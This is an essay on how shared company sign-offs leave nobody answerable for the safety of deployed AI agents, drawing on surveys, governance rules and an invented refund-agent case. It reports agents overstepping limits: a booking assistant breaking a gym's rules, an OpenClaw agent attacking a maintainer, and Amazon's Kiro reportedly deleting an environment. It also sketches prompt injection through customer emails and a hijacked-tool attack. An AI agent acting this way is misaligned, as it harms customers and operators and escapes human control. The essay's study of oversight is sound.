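# Diffused accountability in company decisions to deploy AI agents

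## How a company approves an AI agent, and what accountability means

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other systems to reach a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. It may send messages, pay bills, or change and delete records. Companies buy or build agents for customer service, IT support, programming and purchasing. Several departments usually have to sign off on an agent before it can work with real data, money or customers. Together, these sign-offs make up the *deployment approval*.

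Accountability becomes diffuse when everyone on the approval list signs but nobody has to answer for the conclusion that matters most, that the agent's likely harms are acceptable in this use and with these permissions. That conclusion is the *safety judgement*. Political scientists found this problem in ministries and committees, and philosophers of computing found it in software projects, well before companies could buy AI agents.

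### What sets an agent apart from ordinary software

Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes what surrounds the model: written instructions, a memory, tools for working in other systems, and controls that limit the whole system. An agent's *action-space* is the range of things it can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. Its *autonomy* is how far it chooses its own steps. The buyer has a say in both. The same product may read a folder at one company and move money at another, so approving the product determines little about what the agent will be able to do or how independently it will act.

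The most obvious difference between an agent and a chatbot is that the agent acts. If a chatbot misreads the refund policy, it gives a wrong answer that an employee may catch, whereas an agent that makes the same mistake pays out the money. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government agency responsible for cyber security, commented on a press report that an AI assistant using a gym's booking system had reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and had taken another customer off a waiting list. The assistant got the user what they wanted, but in a way they had never explicitly approved, and it could not undo what it had done.

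Someone also gives an agent its permissions, sometimes far more than the task needs. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than they hold themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical company that lets an agent handle purchasing approvals. To reduce friction, the company grants the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and it checks those permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on it. Each of these steps is an ordinary administrative choice. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's permissions, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the identity of a trusted agent.

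A conventional refund program pays when a written rule is met, so a tester who runs the same order through it twice can expect the same result. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that identical prompts can lead an agent to different actions, so a test before launch only samples its behaviour. After approval, the supplier may also replace the model that interprets the agent's instructions, while the agent's name, contract and permissions stay the same. PwC Singapore, whose system for drafting reports IMDA presents as a case, assigns one internal team to watch for model changes and manage updates. A company without such a team may be running a version that none of its approvers saw.

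### An invented example: the refund agent

The retailer in this example and its figures are invented. It sells household goods online and wants to buy a refund agent from a software supplier. The agent would take requests from customers' emails, read customer records, send replies and pay refunds of up to 500 euros without human approval. The head of customer service is the agent's sponsor, and her request then goes to six more approvers.

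| Approver | What it checks | What it assumes somebody else has checked |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service sponsor | Whether the agent shortens waiting times and costs less than the staff hours it saves | Security and the AI committee will stop anything dangerous |
| Procurement | Price, contract length, the supplier's finances and references | The sponsor has made sure that the product does the job |
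| Security | Logins, encryption, the supplier's certificates, whether outsiders can break in | The agent needs every permission on the sponsor's list |
| Legal and privacy | The legal ground for using customer data, the contract's liability clauses | Security has confirmed that the agent can open only the records it needs |
| Finance | The 500-euro limit, and whether each refund reaches the accounts | Somebody has tested that the agent pays only refunds that are due |
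| AI committee | The stated purpose, the risk category, and whether every department has signed | Each signature means that the department found the agent safe |
| IT operations | Whether the agent connects to the systems and who receives the alerts | The committee has settled whether the agent should run at all |

Each of these checks is sensible, but the agent can pass all of them and still be a bad idea. Finance accepts a limit of 500 euros per request because a human clerk has the same limit. But a clerk settles perhaps 40 requests a day, so paying the maximum every time would cost the retailer 20,000 euros a day. If the agent settles 3,000 requests a day, the same limit allows it to pay out 1.5 million euros.

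The permissions have a similar flaw. Reading customer records is fairly harmless if a program can't send messages, and sending emails is fairly harmless if it has no access to private data. The refund agent can do both, and it also reads messages from strangers. Any of them could hide an instruction in a complaint telling the agent to email them private data, which security specialists call prompt injection. Legal approved the access to records, and the sponsor asked for the ability to send emails. Security tested whether outsiders could break into the system, but prompt injection doesn't require breaking in.

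The assumptions in the last column are circular. The sponsor relies on security, security relies on the sponsor's list, and both rely on a committee that relies on them. The committee sees the whole file, so it is the most likely place for the missing judgement to be made, but most of what it reviews is signatures.

Official guidance might not have helped the retailer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A program with access to customer records and a payment system hardly fits that description, but none of the seven approvers is responsible for checking the file against it. The same agencies tell organisations to define risk ownership in their policies, but let them choose the owner. IMDA suggests duties for leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users, but leaves "organisations" to decide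 whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Guidance for every size and kind of organisation may not be able to be more specific.

Companies can ask themselves the question. Dayos, an automation firm among IMDA's cases, did so before it replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. It scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, which make up 60% of tickets, without an engineer, subject to a biweekly audit. An engineer has to approve the fix for another 30%, and the agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes production deployments and security changes. The case reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licences but no error rates, so it is evidence that a company can make a safety judgement, but not of how good this one was. The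 refund agent would score badly on whether a mistake can be undone, because the retailer may struggle to recover a refund from a fraudster and cannot take back a leaked address.

Each of the retailer's seven departments answered its own question, but nobody asked any of them whether the agent was safe enough to run with the permissions it had.

### Accountability, responsibility, authority and liability

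A widely used definition of accountability comes from political science. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in the definition because without it the actor is only supplying information. The consequences can be informal, such as a damaged reputation, and they can also be rewards.

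Transparency fails this test because an open record does not oblige anyone to answer questions. Control is broader than accountability because it includes orders, financial incentives and rules such as the 500-euro limit, which direct behaviour without requiring anyone to explain themselves. Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what somebody has already done, although he adds that people who expect a bad verdict often change their behaviour beforehand. Bovens wrote about public bodies, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies his definition to machine learning. The paper draws four questions from it: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances.

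Suppose that over one weekend the refund agent pays 900 refunds to fraudsters and emails some of them other customers' addresses. On Monday the retailer's board, acting as the forum, calls in the approvers. The sponsor justifies the business case, the security lead justifies the login tests, and finance explains where the limit came from. The board can question all of them and could dismiss any of them. But none of the approvers has to justify the decision to let the agent run, because none of them made that decision as their own.

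In everyday speech, people often confuse accountability with related terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility is frequently confused with liability, which narrows the discussion to who must compensate whom. *Responsibility* is the broadest of these terms and covers both having a task and having contributed to an outcome. The engineer who connected the agent to the payment system is responsible in both senses but had no *authority*, the formal power to approve or reject. The AI committee has that authority but may never have to explain how it used it.

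*Liability* is the legal duty to pay or be punished for a harm. If the customers whose addresses leaked win compensation, the retailer pays, and the supplier may owe the retailer a share under their contract. The companies can make these payments without any employee explaining what happened.

### Diffusion of responsibility and the problem of many hands

The phrase "nobody was responsible" can describe two different failures. Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people to feel less responsible, do less and work less carefully when others share the task. It happens before the outcome, and psychologists study it in experiments. The problem of many hands appears afterwards, when many people have contributed to an outcome and a forum struggles to find anyone answerable for it. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) use both names for a single barrier. In the case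 of the refund agent, either failure can occur without the other.

Suppose the security lead skims the list of permissions because six other approvers will see the file. This is diffusion of responsibility but not the problem of many hands, because the retailer's records show that checking the list was her task alone, and the board can establish within an hour who failed to do what.

Suppose all seven approvers work as if everything depended on them. The supplier later updates the model, and the new version is slightly more likely to treat a request inside an email as an instruction. The email permission lets the agent send out addresses, and the 500-euro limit doesn't cap the total. If any one of these had been different, the loss would have been smaller or would not have happened. So even when nobody slacks, the board cannot say whose decision caused the loss.

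The two failures need different remedies. A complete log of who approved what helps the board on Monday morning, but only evidence can show whether it makes the security lead read more carefully in the first place.

Bovens describes four ways a forum can assign accountability when many hands were involved. It can hold the organisation itself to account, as courts often do, without identifying the individuals responsible. It can have the chief answer for everyone. It can hold any one member answerable for the whole, which Bovens finds hard to square with modern moral intuitions except in small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. (The retailer's AI committee might count as one if it votes as a body.) Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers this last option morally far more adequate than making the chief or any one member answer for all, but it requires the most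 evidence about who did what, which a forum lacks when many people contributed.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems, one of which is many hands. The second is "bugs", which developers present as a natural hazard of software for which nobody is to blame. The third is using the computer as a scapegoat, as the retailer would if it told customers that the AI had paid the money out. The fourth is ownership without liability, where software companies keep the rights to a product while their terms of service disclaim liability for its harms. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, argue that machine learning makes it easier to blame bugs, because every statistical model has some error rate and its makers can plausibly call any single mistake expected.

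Cooper and colleagues think people can at least weaken these barriers. Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible however hard anyone tries, because they contain no actor able to explain, submit to judgement and bear consequences. Drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they wrote 20 diagnostic questions to test for such conditions, and found 17 of the 20 conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. An OpenClaw agent using an invented human identity had attacked a volunteer software maintainer after its code was rejected, and its operator could not be identified. This is a single extreme case, which Nguyen and colleagues chose and scored themselves. The retailer is in a better position because it has a board, a payroll and a contract with its supplier, so there are people who could be held accountable.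 Nguyen and colleagues also accept that accountability can become possible once the arrangement changes.

### Four positions on who should own the judgement

Proposals for improving this arrangement fall into four groups. The first has the company name one person who decides whether the agent runs and answers for the result. The second keeps approval shared but adds independent reviewers who do not report to the sponsor and gain nothing from approval. The third relies on liability, on the reasoning that a retailer and a supplier who must pay for harm will work out their own internal arrangements. The fourth assigns responsibility for the running system after launch to people who have both the authority to stop the agent and the capacity to understand it. This is meant to avoid what some writers call a responsibility vacuum, in which a decision takes effect although nobody had both the authority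 to stop it and the capacity to understand it.

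## Who owns the decision in practice

IBM surveyed more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East, as Gibson reports in *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026). Nearly all (98%) said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, and 26% had a board committee for it. But when IBM asked which role was responsible for adverse outcomes from AI agents, only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information officer (CIO) or chief technology officer (CTO). If each executive could pick only one role, they must have given at least six different answers.

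These two results are compatible, because a board can take responsibility for AI risk in general without looking at any particular agent. Few directors are likely to read a list of an agent's permissions.

### Which role answers for AI

*About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports on another 2026 survey of 514 chief information security officers (CISOs) by IANS, which sells security research and advice, and Artico Search, an executive recruiter. When asked which executive is primarily accountable for AI governance, 15% to 19% of the CISOs, depending on company size, said that no single executive is.

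For *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026), the research firm Verdantix interviewed 306 senior leaders responsible for AI strategy about who makes the final decision on major AI investments. The software company ABBYY commissioned the pollster Opinium to ask 1,200 senior managers in six countries who should be responsible when AI produces harmful or incorrect outputs.

| Survey | What it asked, in substance | Most common answer |
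|---|---|---|
| IBM, reported by Gibson | Which role is responsible for adverse outcomes from AI agents | CIO or CTO, 17% |
| IANS and Artico Search, reported by Hinton | Which executive holds primary accountability for AI governance | Revenue under $1 billion: CISO, 26%. From $1 billion to $10 billion: CIO, 38%. Above that: chief AI officer, 22% |
| Verdantix | Who makes the final decision on major AI investments | Chief executive, 40% |
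| ABBYY | Who should be responsible for harmful or incorrect outputs | The company and its vendor together, 31% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions asked. At the retailer, the chief executive could approve the AI budget and the CIO could run AI governance, and both could do their jobs well without asking whether the refund agent should be able to send emails. The respondents matter too. Security chiefs at small companies named their own role most often, and the 22% for chief AI officers at the largest companies represents only about 16 of 73 respondents.

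ABBYY's respondents chose mostly between organisations. Shared responsibility was the most common answer, followed by the company using the AI (26%), the vendor (20%), the end user (12%) and regulators (10%). Choosing "the company using the AI" doesn't identify who inside the company should be held responsible. In *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*, Bramwell (2026) reports similar uncertainty from a Wharton business school study, where managers said it was unclear whom to hold responsible as companies give AI systems more autonomy.

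Few chief AI officers seem to control AI investment, though they look like obvious owners of the decision to deploy. About 48% of Verdantix's respondents said their company has a chief AI officer, but only 4% said this person has the final word on major AI investments. IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 executives in charge of AI, including chief AI officers and heads of AI, between April and June 2026. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports that 18% of them had full control over AI investment decisions. It also reports that 73% said their organisation had identified which decisions need human oversight, and 61% said it had set out AI decision rights clearly and applied them consistently. The 61% figure may be too high because these executives were partly grading their own work.

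Someone can also be accountable for an agent without having much say over it. In a separate study of 2,000 technology executives, IBM (2026) found that two-thirds of CIOs and CTOs say their companies hold them accountable for AI systems they do not fully control. People Matters reports the figure as 67%, from respondents in 33 countries. Few executives fully control anything they are accountable for, so IBM's result is less alarming than it sounds. Knowing how many of them could have stopped a particular agent would be more informative.

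Junior employees may not know whom to tell when something goes wrong. In ABBYY's survey, 89% of respondents said that senior leaders know who is responsible for developing, implementing and managing AI, but only 65% said that junior employees do. The gap was wider among the 70 healthcare organisations in the sample, at 87% and 59% (Pennic, *ABBYY Study Finds Healthcare Leaders Can't Agree Who Is Responsible*, 2026). The respondents were senior managers, so the figures for junior employees are guesses. If those guesses are roughly right, a customer-service clerk who notices a strange run of refunds may well not know who can switch the agent off.

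### How much the approval process controls

Vanson Bourne, a market research company, ran the largest of these surveys, questioning 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. More than half said their teams' AI systems can act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, also reports that 87% want a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, and that 37% say AI has confused who owns a decision. The article quotes the chief executive of Avanade, an IT consultancy, but does not say who paid for the survey or how its questions were worded.

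Neither figure is easy to interpret without the wording of the questions. Few managers would claim that their controls need no improvement, so a high number was almost guaranteed. "Who owns a decision" could refer to the choice to deploy an agent or to one of the thousands of choices the agent then makes, such as whether to refund a purchase. Confusion about who owns a refund decision is a much smaller problem than confusion about who owns the deployment.

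Eighty-seven per cent also want faster authorisation for AI projects, and 91% of that group want more effective approval, monitoring and control. Both demands can be reasonable, because a process can be too slow and too weak at once. The retailer's seven sign-offs, for example, might take three months and still miss the flaw in the 500-euro limit.

The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) commissioned Atomik Research to poll 500 business leaders at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees in January and February 2026. Half said that their AI governance or ethics leaders have full independent authority to halt a high-priority or revenue-generating project that fails the company's safety and ethical guardrails. Another 42% said that halting such a project requires the intervention or approval of the board or chief executive. In those companies, a governance lead can object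 to an agent, but the decision belongs to the board or chief executive, who have many other responsibilities and a strong interest in revenue.

Many projects never reach a review where someone could object. The same leaders estimated that 52% of AI initiatives started by individual departments run without formal approval or oversight, and 85% said their company puts speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting before launch. When an agent skips deployment approval, the department that switched it on owns the decision in practice, although that department may not think it made a judgment.

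In September 2026 EY (2026) published a second survey, of senior AI executives, on the gap between autonomous AI and its oversight. Neely (2026), who advises companies on AI governance, reports in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* that the respondents were 202 decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Almost all (98%) had a formal AI governance policy, but 47% acknowledged that their company had bypassed governance at least once to meet a deadline, a figure Gonzalez also gives in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (2026). The 47% is a share of companies, not of deployments. Also, a company with strict rules has more to bypass than a company with loose ones.

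The same survey also supports independent review. Among companies that put a deployment through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems. EY sells assurance, so it has an interest in this result, and a "problem" could be anything from a missing document to an agent that can empty an account. Still, Neely writes that the reviews changed decisions, which the signatures in the retailer's file did not do.

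After launch, somebody has to be able to stop the agent. ABBYY found that 35% of companies using AI have a kill switch, and the same share can roll a system back to an earlier state. In December 2026 EY and Oxford Economics published a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, described in EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). In it, 41% said that agents could make or approve material business decisions, while 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents. EY devised that combined standard, and it is a high one. EY also found that 99% of organisations had had at least one agent problem or near miss that needed intervention in the past year, but that category is too broad to show much difference between companies. The kill-switch figure is simpler and more worrying, because authority to halt an agent is of little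 use to an executive who has no quick way to do it.

### What managers say and what they do

These figures don't measure how many companies had an identifiable person who concluded that a particular agent was safe enough to run. They come from managers describing their own employers, and Pogorelec points out that such answers reflect what managers believe is running. Some of those beliefs are probably wrong, since 26% of respondents in EY's September survey said their company could not detect unauthorised AI agents in its systems. Those respondents could hardly say who had approved such agents.

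Most of the sponsors also sell a remedy. IBM and EY advise companies on AI, ABBYY sells automation software, and IANS sells advice to security chiefs. They have a commercial interest in finding problems with AI governance, though that does not make their numbers false. BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) is more modest. It found little evidence that any one governance model consistently outperforms the others or best prevents failures. This finding suits BSI, a standards body that sells training and services around an AI management standard meant to fit any structure. But the other surveys don't contradict it, because they did not compare how often agents failed under different kinds of owner.

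Company disclosures are a check on what managers say. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO study of 2,972 companies, based on public documents and companies' own survey responses. Thomson Reuters reports that 72% conduct no AI impact assessments. BSI's summary of the same study says 40% have AI oversight at board or committee level, far below the 98% that IBM found with board-level responsibility. The samples differ, and a company that oversees AI without reporting it may be counted as having no oversight. The true share for large companies could lie anywhere between the two figures, so the 98% warrants some suspicion.

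In *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with more than 1,200 managers that varied the description of the AI whose work the managers were checking. Managers found 18% fewer errors when the researchers presented the AI as an employee. The share of accountability for errors assigned to individuals fell by 9 percentage points, and the share assigned to the AI rose by 8.

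In one version of the study, the AI was a team member called Alex-3. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, managers in that group monitored the work 16% less intensively than managers reviewing the output of an unnamed AI tool, and they relied more on additional reviews by others. One manager told the researchers that their organisation has an agent called Kevin, and when something goes wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

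The experiment tested document review, a smaller task than approving a deployment, and the managers had no customers to lose. Still, a name made people check less carefully, and a company can add one at no cost and is unlikely to think of it as a safety decision. The practice is common. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly a third of the managers in the study said their organisation presents AI as a teammate or employee, and more than 20% said it lists agents on organisation charts. Listing an agent under a supervisor can make it look as if somebody has settled who is responsible for it, but the agent can't explain itself to a board or lose its job.

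### Amazon and the Kiro agent

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, made changes using the company's own AI coding agent, Kiro. Four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption, mainly in China. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports their account and Amazon's reply. One of the newspaper's sources said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the sources also said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as human workers, and that their output did not get the approval that human work would usually need.

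Amazon disputes much of this. It says the interruption affected only one tool, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Employees told the *Financial Times* that it was at least the second recent disruption involving the company's AI tools, but Amazon calls the claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false". It attributes the interruption to "user error, not AI error", saying that a staff member had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon wrote an internal report on the cause but did not publish it, so outsiders have only the company's statement and anonymous sources to rely on.

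Amazon has a point about the permissions, since an engineer with the same access could have deleted the same environment with one careless command, and nobody would have blamed the engineer's tools. But "user error" describes only the cause, and several people at Amazon had made judgements before the user did anything.

Kiro's designers set it to ask by default for authorisation before taking any action, and users configure which actions it may take. This is sensible, because an agent that could never work alone would be useless, but it leaves each user to decide when Kiro can safely act without asking. The public accounts do not establish whether an engineer approved the deletion when Kiro asked or had already configured it to skip that step. The engineer misjudged one action in the first case, and in the second decided in advance that Kiro's actions didn't need review.

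Someone also set up the permissions, but Amazon has not publicly identified who did so or who should have checked them. "Broader than expected" implies that somebody at Amazon expected the system to allow less access than it did. IMDA's rule against giving an agent wider permissions than one's own would not have helped, because Amazon was following it if Kiro had the same permissions as its user. The user's own permissions were too wide, and an agent can use excess permissions that a careful human might have left unused for years.

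The engineers then decided to let the agent act. Their company's leadership wanted 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week and tracked adoption closely. The target gave people a reason to use Kiro, though it did not require anyone to let the agent work unsupervised on a live system.

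## The case for one named owner

Supporters of a named owner want a company to choose one person to decide whether an agent like Kiro is safe to run, and to do so before the agent starts work. Other departments still check the logins, the contract and the spending limit, but they advise the owner, who makes the safety judgement.

### The argument and how to test it

The case starts from the claim that when several people own a decision, each can assume that somebody else has judged the whole. The retailer's approvers did this. Any company can check for this by asking its approvers, separately and soon after they sign, who concluded that the agent was safe enough to run. If they all give the same name, and that person agrees, the claim is false for that company. A stricter test would give reviewers a file with a flaw that falls between departments, such as a payment limit copied from a human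 clerk. The company would tell some reviewers that they alone decide, and others that six colleagues will also sign. If both groups catch the flaw equally often, sharing the decision did no harm.

Supporters also claim that people examine a decision more carefully when they know they will have to answer for it. A company could test this by telling a random half of its reviewers, before they open the file, that the board will question them about it, and then comparing how many flaws each half finds. It should count flaws because reviewers who expect questions may spend longer, write more or refuse approval more often without finding more problems. Psychologists have run similar experiments, and British regulators have applied the idea to senior bank managers since 2016.

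The remaining claim is that people need a specific person to question after a failure. To test it, a researcher could compare incidents at companies with and without named owners, recording whether anyone explained the decision to run the agent and how long that took. This claim could be true even if the other two are false, because the retailer's board can still question an owner who is no more careful than a committee. In that case, naming an owner would help the company learn from the fraudulent refunds but would not make them less likely.

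The refund agent raises questions about security, privacy law, accounting and how a language model treats instructions hidden in a stranger's email. Few people are expert in all four, but supporters of a single owner reply that she can decide on other people's advice, as a judge does with expert witnesses. She has to ask whether anyone has tested for prompt injection and what they found, but she doesn't have to know how to run the test. She also has to combine the answers. For example, finance knows the limit per refund and IT operations knows how many requests the agent can settle in a day, and she has to make sure someone multiplies the two to find the most the agent could refund in a day.

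I think this reply works only if the owner really uses the advice.

An owner who approves a deployment only because seven advisers approved it hasn't judged the risk herself. A board can find out whether she has by asking her to describe, without notes, the worst outcome the agent could plausibly cause and why she accepted that risk.

### Three answers that name nobody

*AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility*, a March 2026 column in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, gives a practitioner's version of the argument. The columnist spent several months talking to senior managers, lawyers and executives about who is responsible for AI, and kept hearing the same answers. Some said "We have a committee" or "IT says it's fine", and others said they trusted their staff to use AI responsibly.

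The columnist does not object to committees, but points out that they exist to deliberate and recommend, and that their members usually have full workloads already. IT departments can establish that a tool is secure, stable and compatible with other systems, but it is a mistake for senior leaders to treat this as approval of everything else, including the legal and professional risks. A company that relies on trust in its staff leaves each employee to decide when to use AI and how to check it, so after a mistake it may be hard to tell whether the employee or the organisation failed. Such a company passes the judgement down to whoever is using the tool rather than spreading it among approvers. Amazon did this by letting engineers configure what Kiro could do without asking.

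The column is good evidence that thoughtful managers give these answers. It doesn't show that agents fail more often at their companies, because it has no counts of organisations or failures and mostly concerns tools that draft and summarise. The columnist wants organisations to designate an owner of AI risk, as they do for other risks that cut across departments, which is a looser remedy than one owner per agent. A company could follow this advice by appointing an executive who doesn't know the refund agent exists, much as the boards in IBM's survey took on AI risk in general.

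### Splitting the role between user and configurer

*Accountability by design in the agentic organization*, from the consultancy McKinsey, divides ownership into two kinds. The person or team that puts agents to work has *end-user accountability*, which means they own the output and must oversee it. Those who build, train or tune the agents have *platform accountability* for the agents' accuracy and safeguards. In McKinsey's example, an online shop uses AI for email campaigns, a marketing manager approves the content, and a marketing operations specialist adjusts the system.

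This division makes sense when a person reviews each output. If a bad email goes out, the shop can ask whether the manager should have caught it or whether the specialist tuned the system badly. McKinsey expects companies to keep the two lines of accountability separate only in this kind of work, where humans lead and agents assist, and to combine them where agents lead or work alone.

McKinsey doesn't explain why, but the refund agent example suggests a reason. Nobody reviews each refund, so the head of customer service can control what the agent sends only through its settings. Suppose she were responsible for what it sends and IT operations were responsible for its settings. If the agent leaked an address in an email, she could reasonably blame IT for giving it access to the address, and IT could reasonably blame her because she is responsible for its emails.

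McKinsey sells advice on organisational design, and it reports no results from companies that have tried the scheme. The scheme's wording also allows a whole team to hold end-user accountability, which could diffuse responsibility again.

McKinsey also imagines one manager with a small human team directing hundreds of agents. Nobody could probably judge that many agents one at a time. The usual reply is to assign ownership by business process rather than by agent. The head of customer service was already accountable for refunds when clerks paid them. If 60 agents now share the work, she can set limits for the whole process on how much money the agents may pay out in a day, which customer data they may read, and whom they may email.

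The reply works less well for a general-purpose assistant that serves many departments. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which writes AI rules for the federal government, lets agencies either treat such a tool as one complex use, with the precautions its riskiest use requires, or treat each use separately, with its own owner. Both options are workable, but the second leaves open who judges a change that affects every use, such as a new model.

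Choosing the owner by who runs the business process also tends to select the deployment's sponsor. The head of customer service, for example, runs refunds and wants the savings, so she would be judging her own proposal.

### What an owner needs

Naming someone as an agent's owner makes them answerable for it, but they need more than the title to decide well. They need at least the power to refuse deployment and stop the agent, access to test results, time, a budget and a successor.

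The owner's refusal has to be final unless someone more senior openly overrules it and becomes the owner. The power to stop the agent matters just as much, because a good decision to deploy may later become a bad one. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) said when announcing guidance on agents that authorised staff should be able to watch a system in real time, intervene, and pause or stop it. The owner should be one of those staff or be able to reach one at any hour. Many companies would first have to build a switch to stop the agent, since few of those in ABBYY's survey had one.

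The owner also needs the full test results, including the failures. If she hears only that testing is complete, she can't tell whether the tests included emails with hidden instructions, or how often the agent followed those instructions.

Time for oversight is easier to promise than to protect. In October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Australian departments planned to add the new post of chief AI officer to existing senior jobs (iTnews, 2025, *Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers*). This may be sensible for a small agency, but an executive who takes on the post without giving up other duties will have little time to read test reports.

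A budget lets the owner pay for further tests, monitoring and a fallback. If the retailer has dismissed its refund clerks, customers stop getting refunds when the agent is switched off. An owner who has formal authority to stop the agent but can't pay for people to take over will hesitate to stop it.

Finally, an agent can stay in use after its owner changes. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal moved its role of accountable official for AI from the chief information officer to the chief operating officer in December 2025, and back in February 2026. APS AI Tracker's *Administrative Review Tribunal* records both changes, and a third in April that made another executive jointly responsible for AI approvals. There may have been good reasons for each change. But if an agent's owner changes this often, each successor should review the evidence and either accept the agent again or stop it.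 Otherwise the company will have an owner who has never judged whether the agent should be running.

### How a responsibility chart can mislead

Many companies record ownership in a responsibility chart known as RACI, after its four labels. For each task, the *responsible* person does the work, the *accountable* person answers for it, and others are *consulted* or *informed*. The usual rule is one accountable person per task, so the chart appears to provide the single named owner that supporters want.

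Suppose the retailer's AI committee notices that nobody owns the refund agent and asks for a responsibility chart. The project manager writes "accountable" next to the refunds manager, who reports to the head of customer service.

| What the refunds manager needs | What she has |
|---|---|
| Power to refuse | The committee approves agents, and she is not a member |
| Power to stop the agent | Only IT operations can switch it off, at a department head's request |
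| Test results | The supplier sent them to security |
| Time | Two hours a week, on top of managing the remaining clerks |
| Budget | None, because the agent's savings have already reduced her department's funds |
| A successor | She changes jobs in May, and nobody updates the chart |

After the weekend of fraudulent refunds, the board knows to call the refunds manager, but she can explain only that she did not choose the agent's permissions, never saw the tests and could not switch it off. The board would learn more by questioning the committee. The retailer could have found this problem before launch by filling in this second table along with the chart. It could then have given her what she lacked or named someone who already had it.

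### Australia's rules on AI owners

Some governments now require named owners for AI. The second version of Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025) took effect on 15 December 2025. It covers, with some exceptions, non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which include the federal departments.

The policy requires an *accountable official*, who answers for how the whole agency carries out the policy, and an *accountable use case owner*, who answers for a particular use of AI. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Strategy and oversight* rules give agencies 12 months from the policy's start, until 15 December 2026, to designate an owner for every use the policy covers. The DTA's *AI use case impact assessment* gives agencies until 30 April 2027 to assess older uses and bring them into line.

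The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* requires the use case owner to register and monitor the use, assess its impact, and recheck that assessment when necessary. The register must include the owner's name and email address, so people know whom to contact with questions after a failure. It must also include the risk rating, and agencies share the register with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months.

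The standard does less to ensure that one person holds the responsibility and can act on it. Accountable officials should have the authority and influence to carry out the policy, but the standard lists no power for use case owners to refuse or stop a use, and no time or budget. Agencies may split the role, and the Digital Transformation Agency recommends that they consider sharing it with their technology area. Owners may also delegate their tasks. An agency could therefore follow every rule and still have two people share ownership, each relying on the other. For high-risk uses, a board or senior executive must also govern the use and receive a review at least once a year.

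The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle* guidance, published in June 2026, is more direct about agents. Agencies should make a human accountable for an agent's behaviour, decisions and outcomes, even when the agent decides over many steps without help, and should make it possible for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. The guidance uses the word "must", but the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* describes the whole document as best practice guidance.

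Australian agencies also have chief AI officers, whose main job is to promote AI. By 1 July 2026, 104 of the 106 agencies that had to appoint one had done so, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* (2026). The government prefers somebody else to be the accountable official, but IP Australia, the patent and trade mark office, gave both roles to its deputy director general because it did not want to separate adoption from risk. Supporters of a named owner could defend this because one person then has to weigh the benefits against the harms, though that person is also under pressure to find that the benefits outweigh the harms.

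### US rules on signatures and waivers

The US rules come closer to requiring one person to make a safety judgement. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued them in an April 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The strictest rules apply to *high-impact* uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

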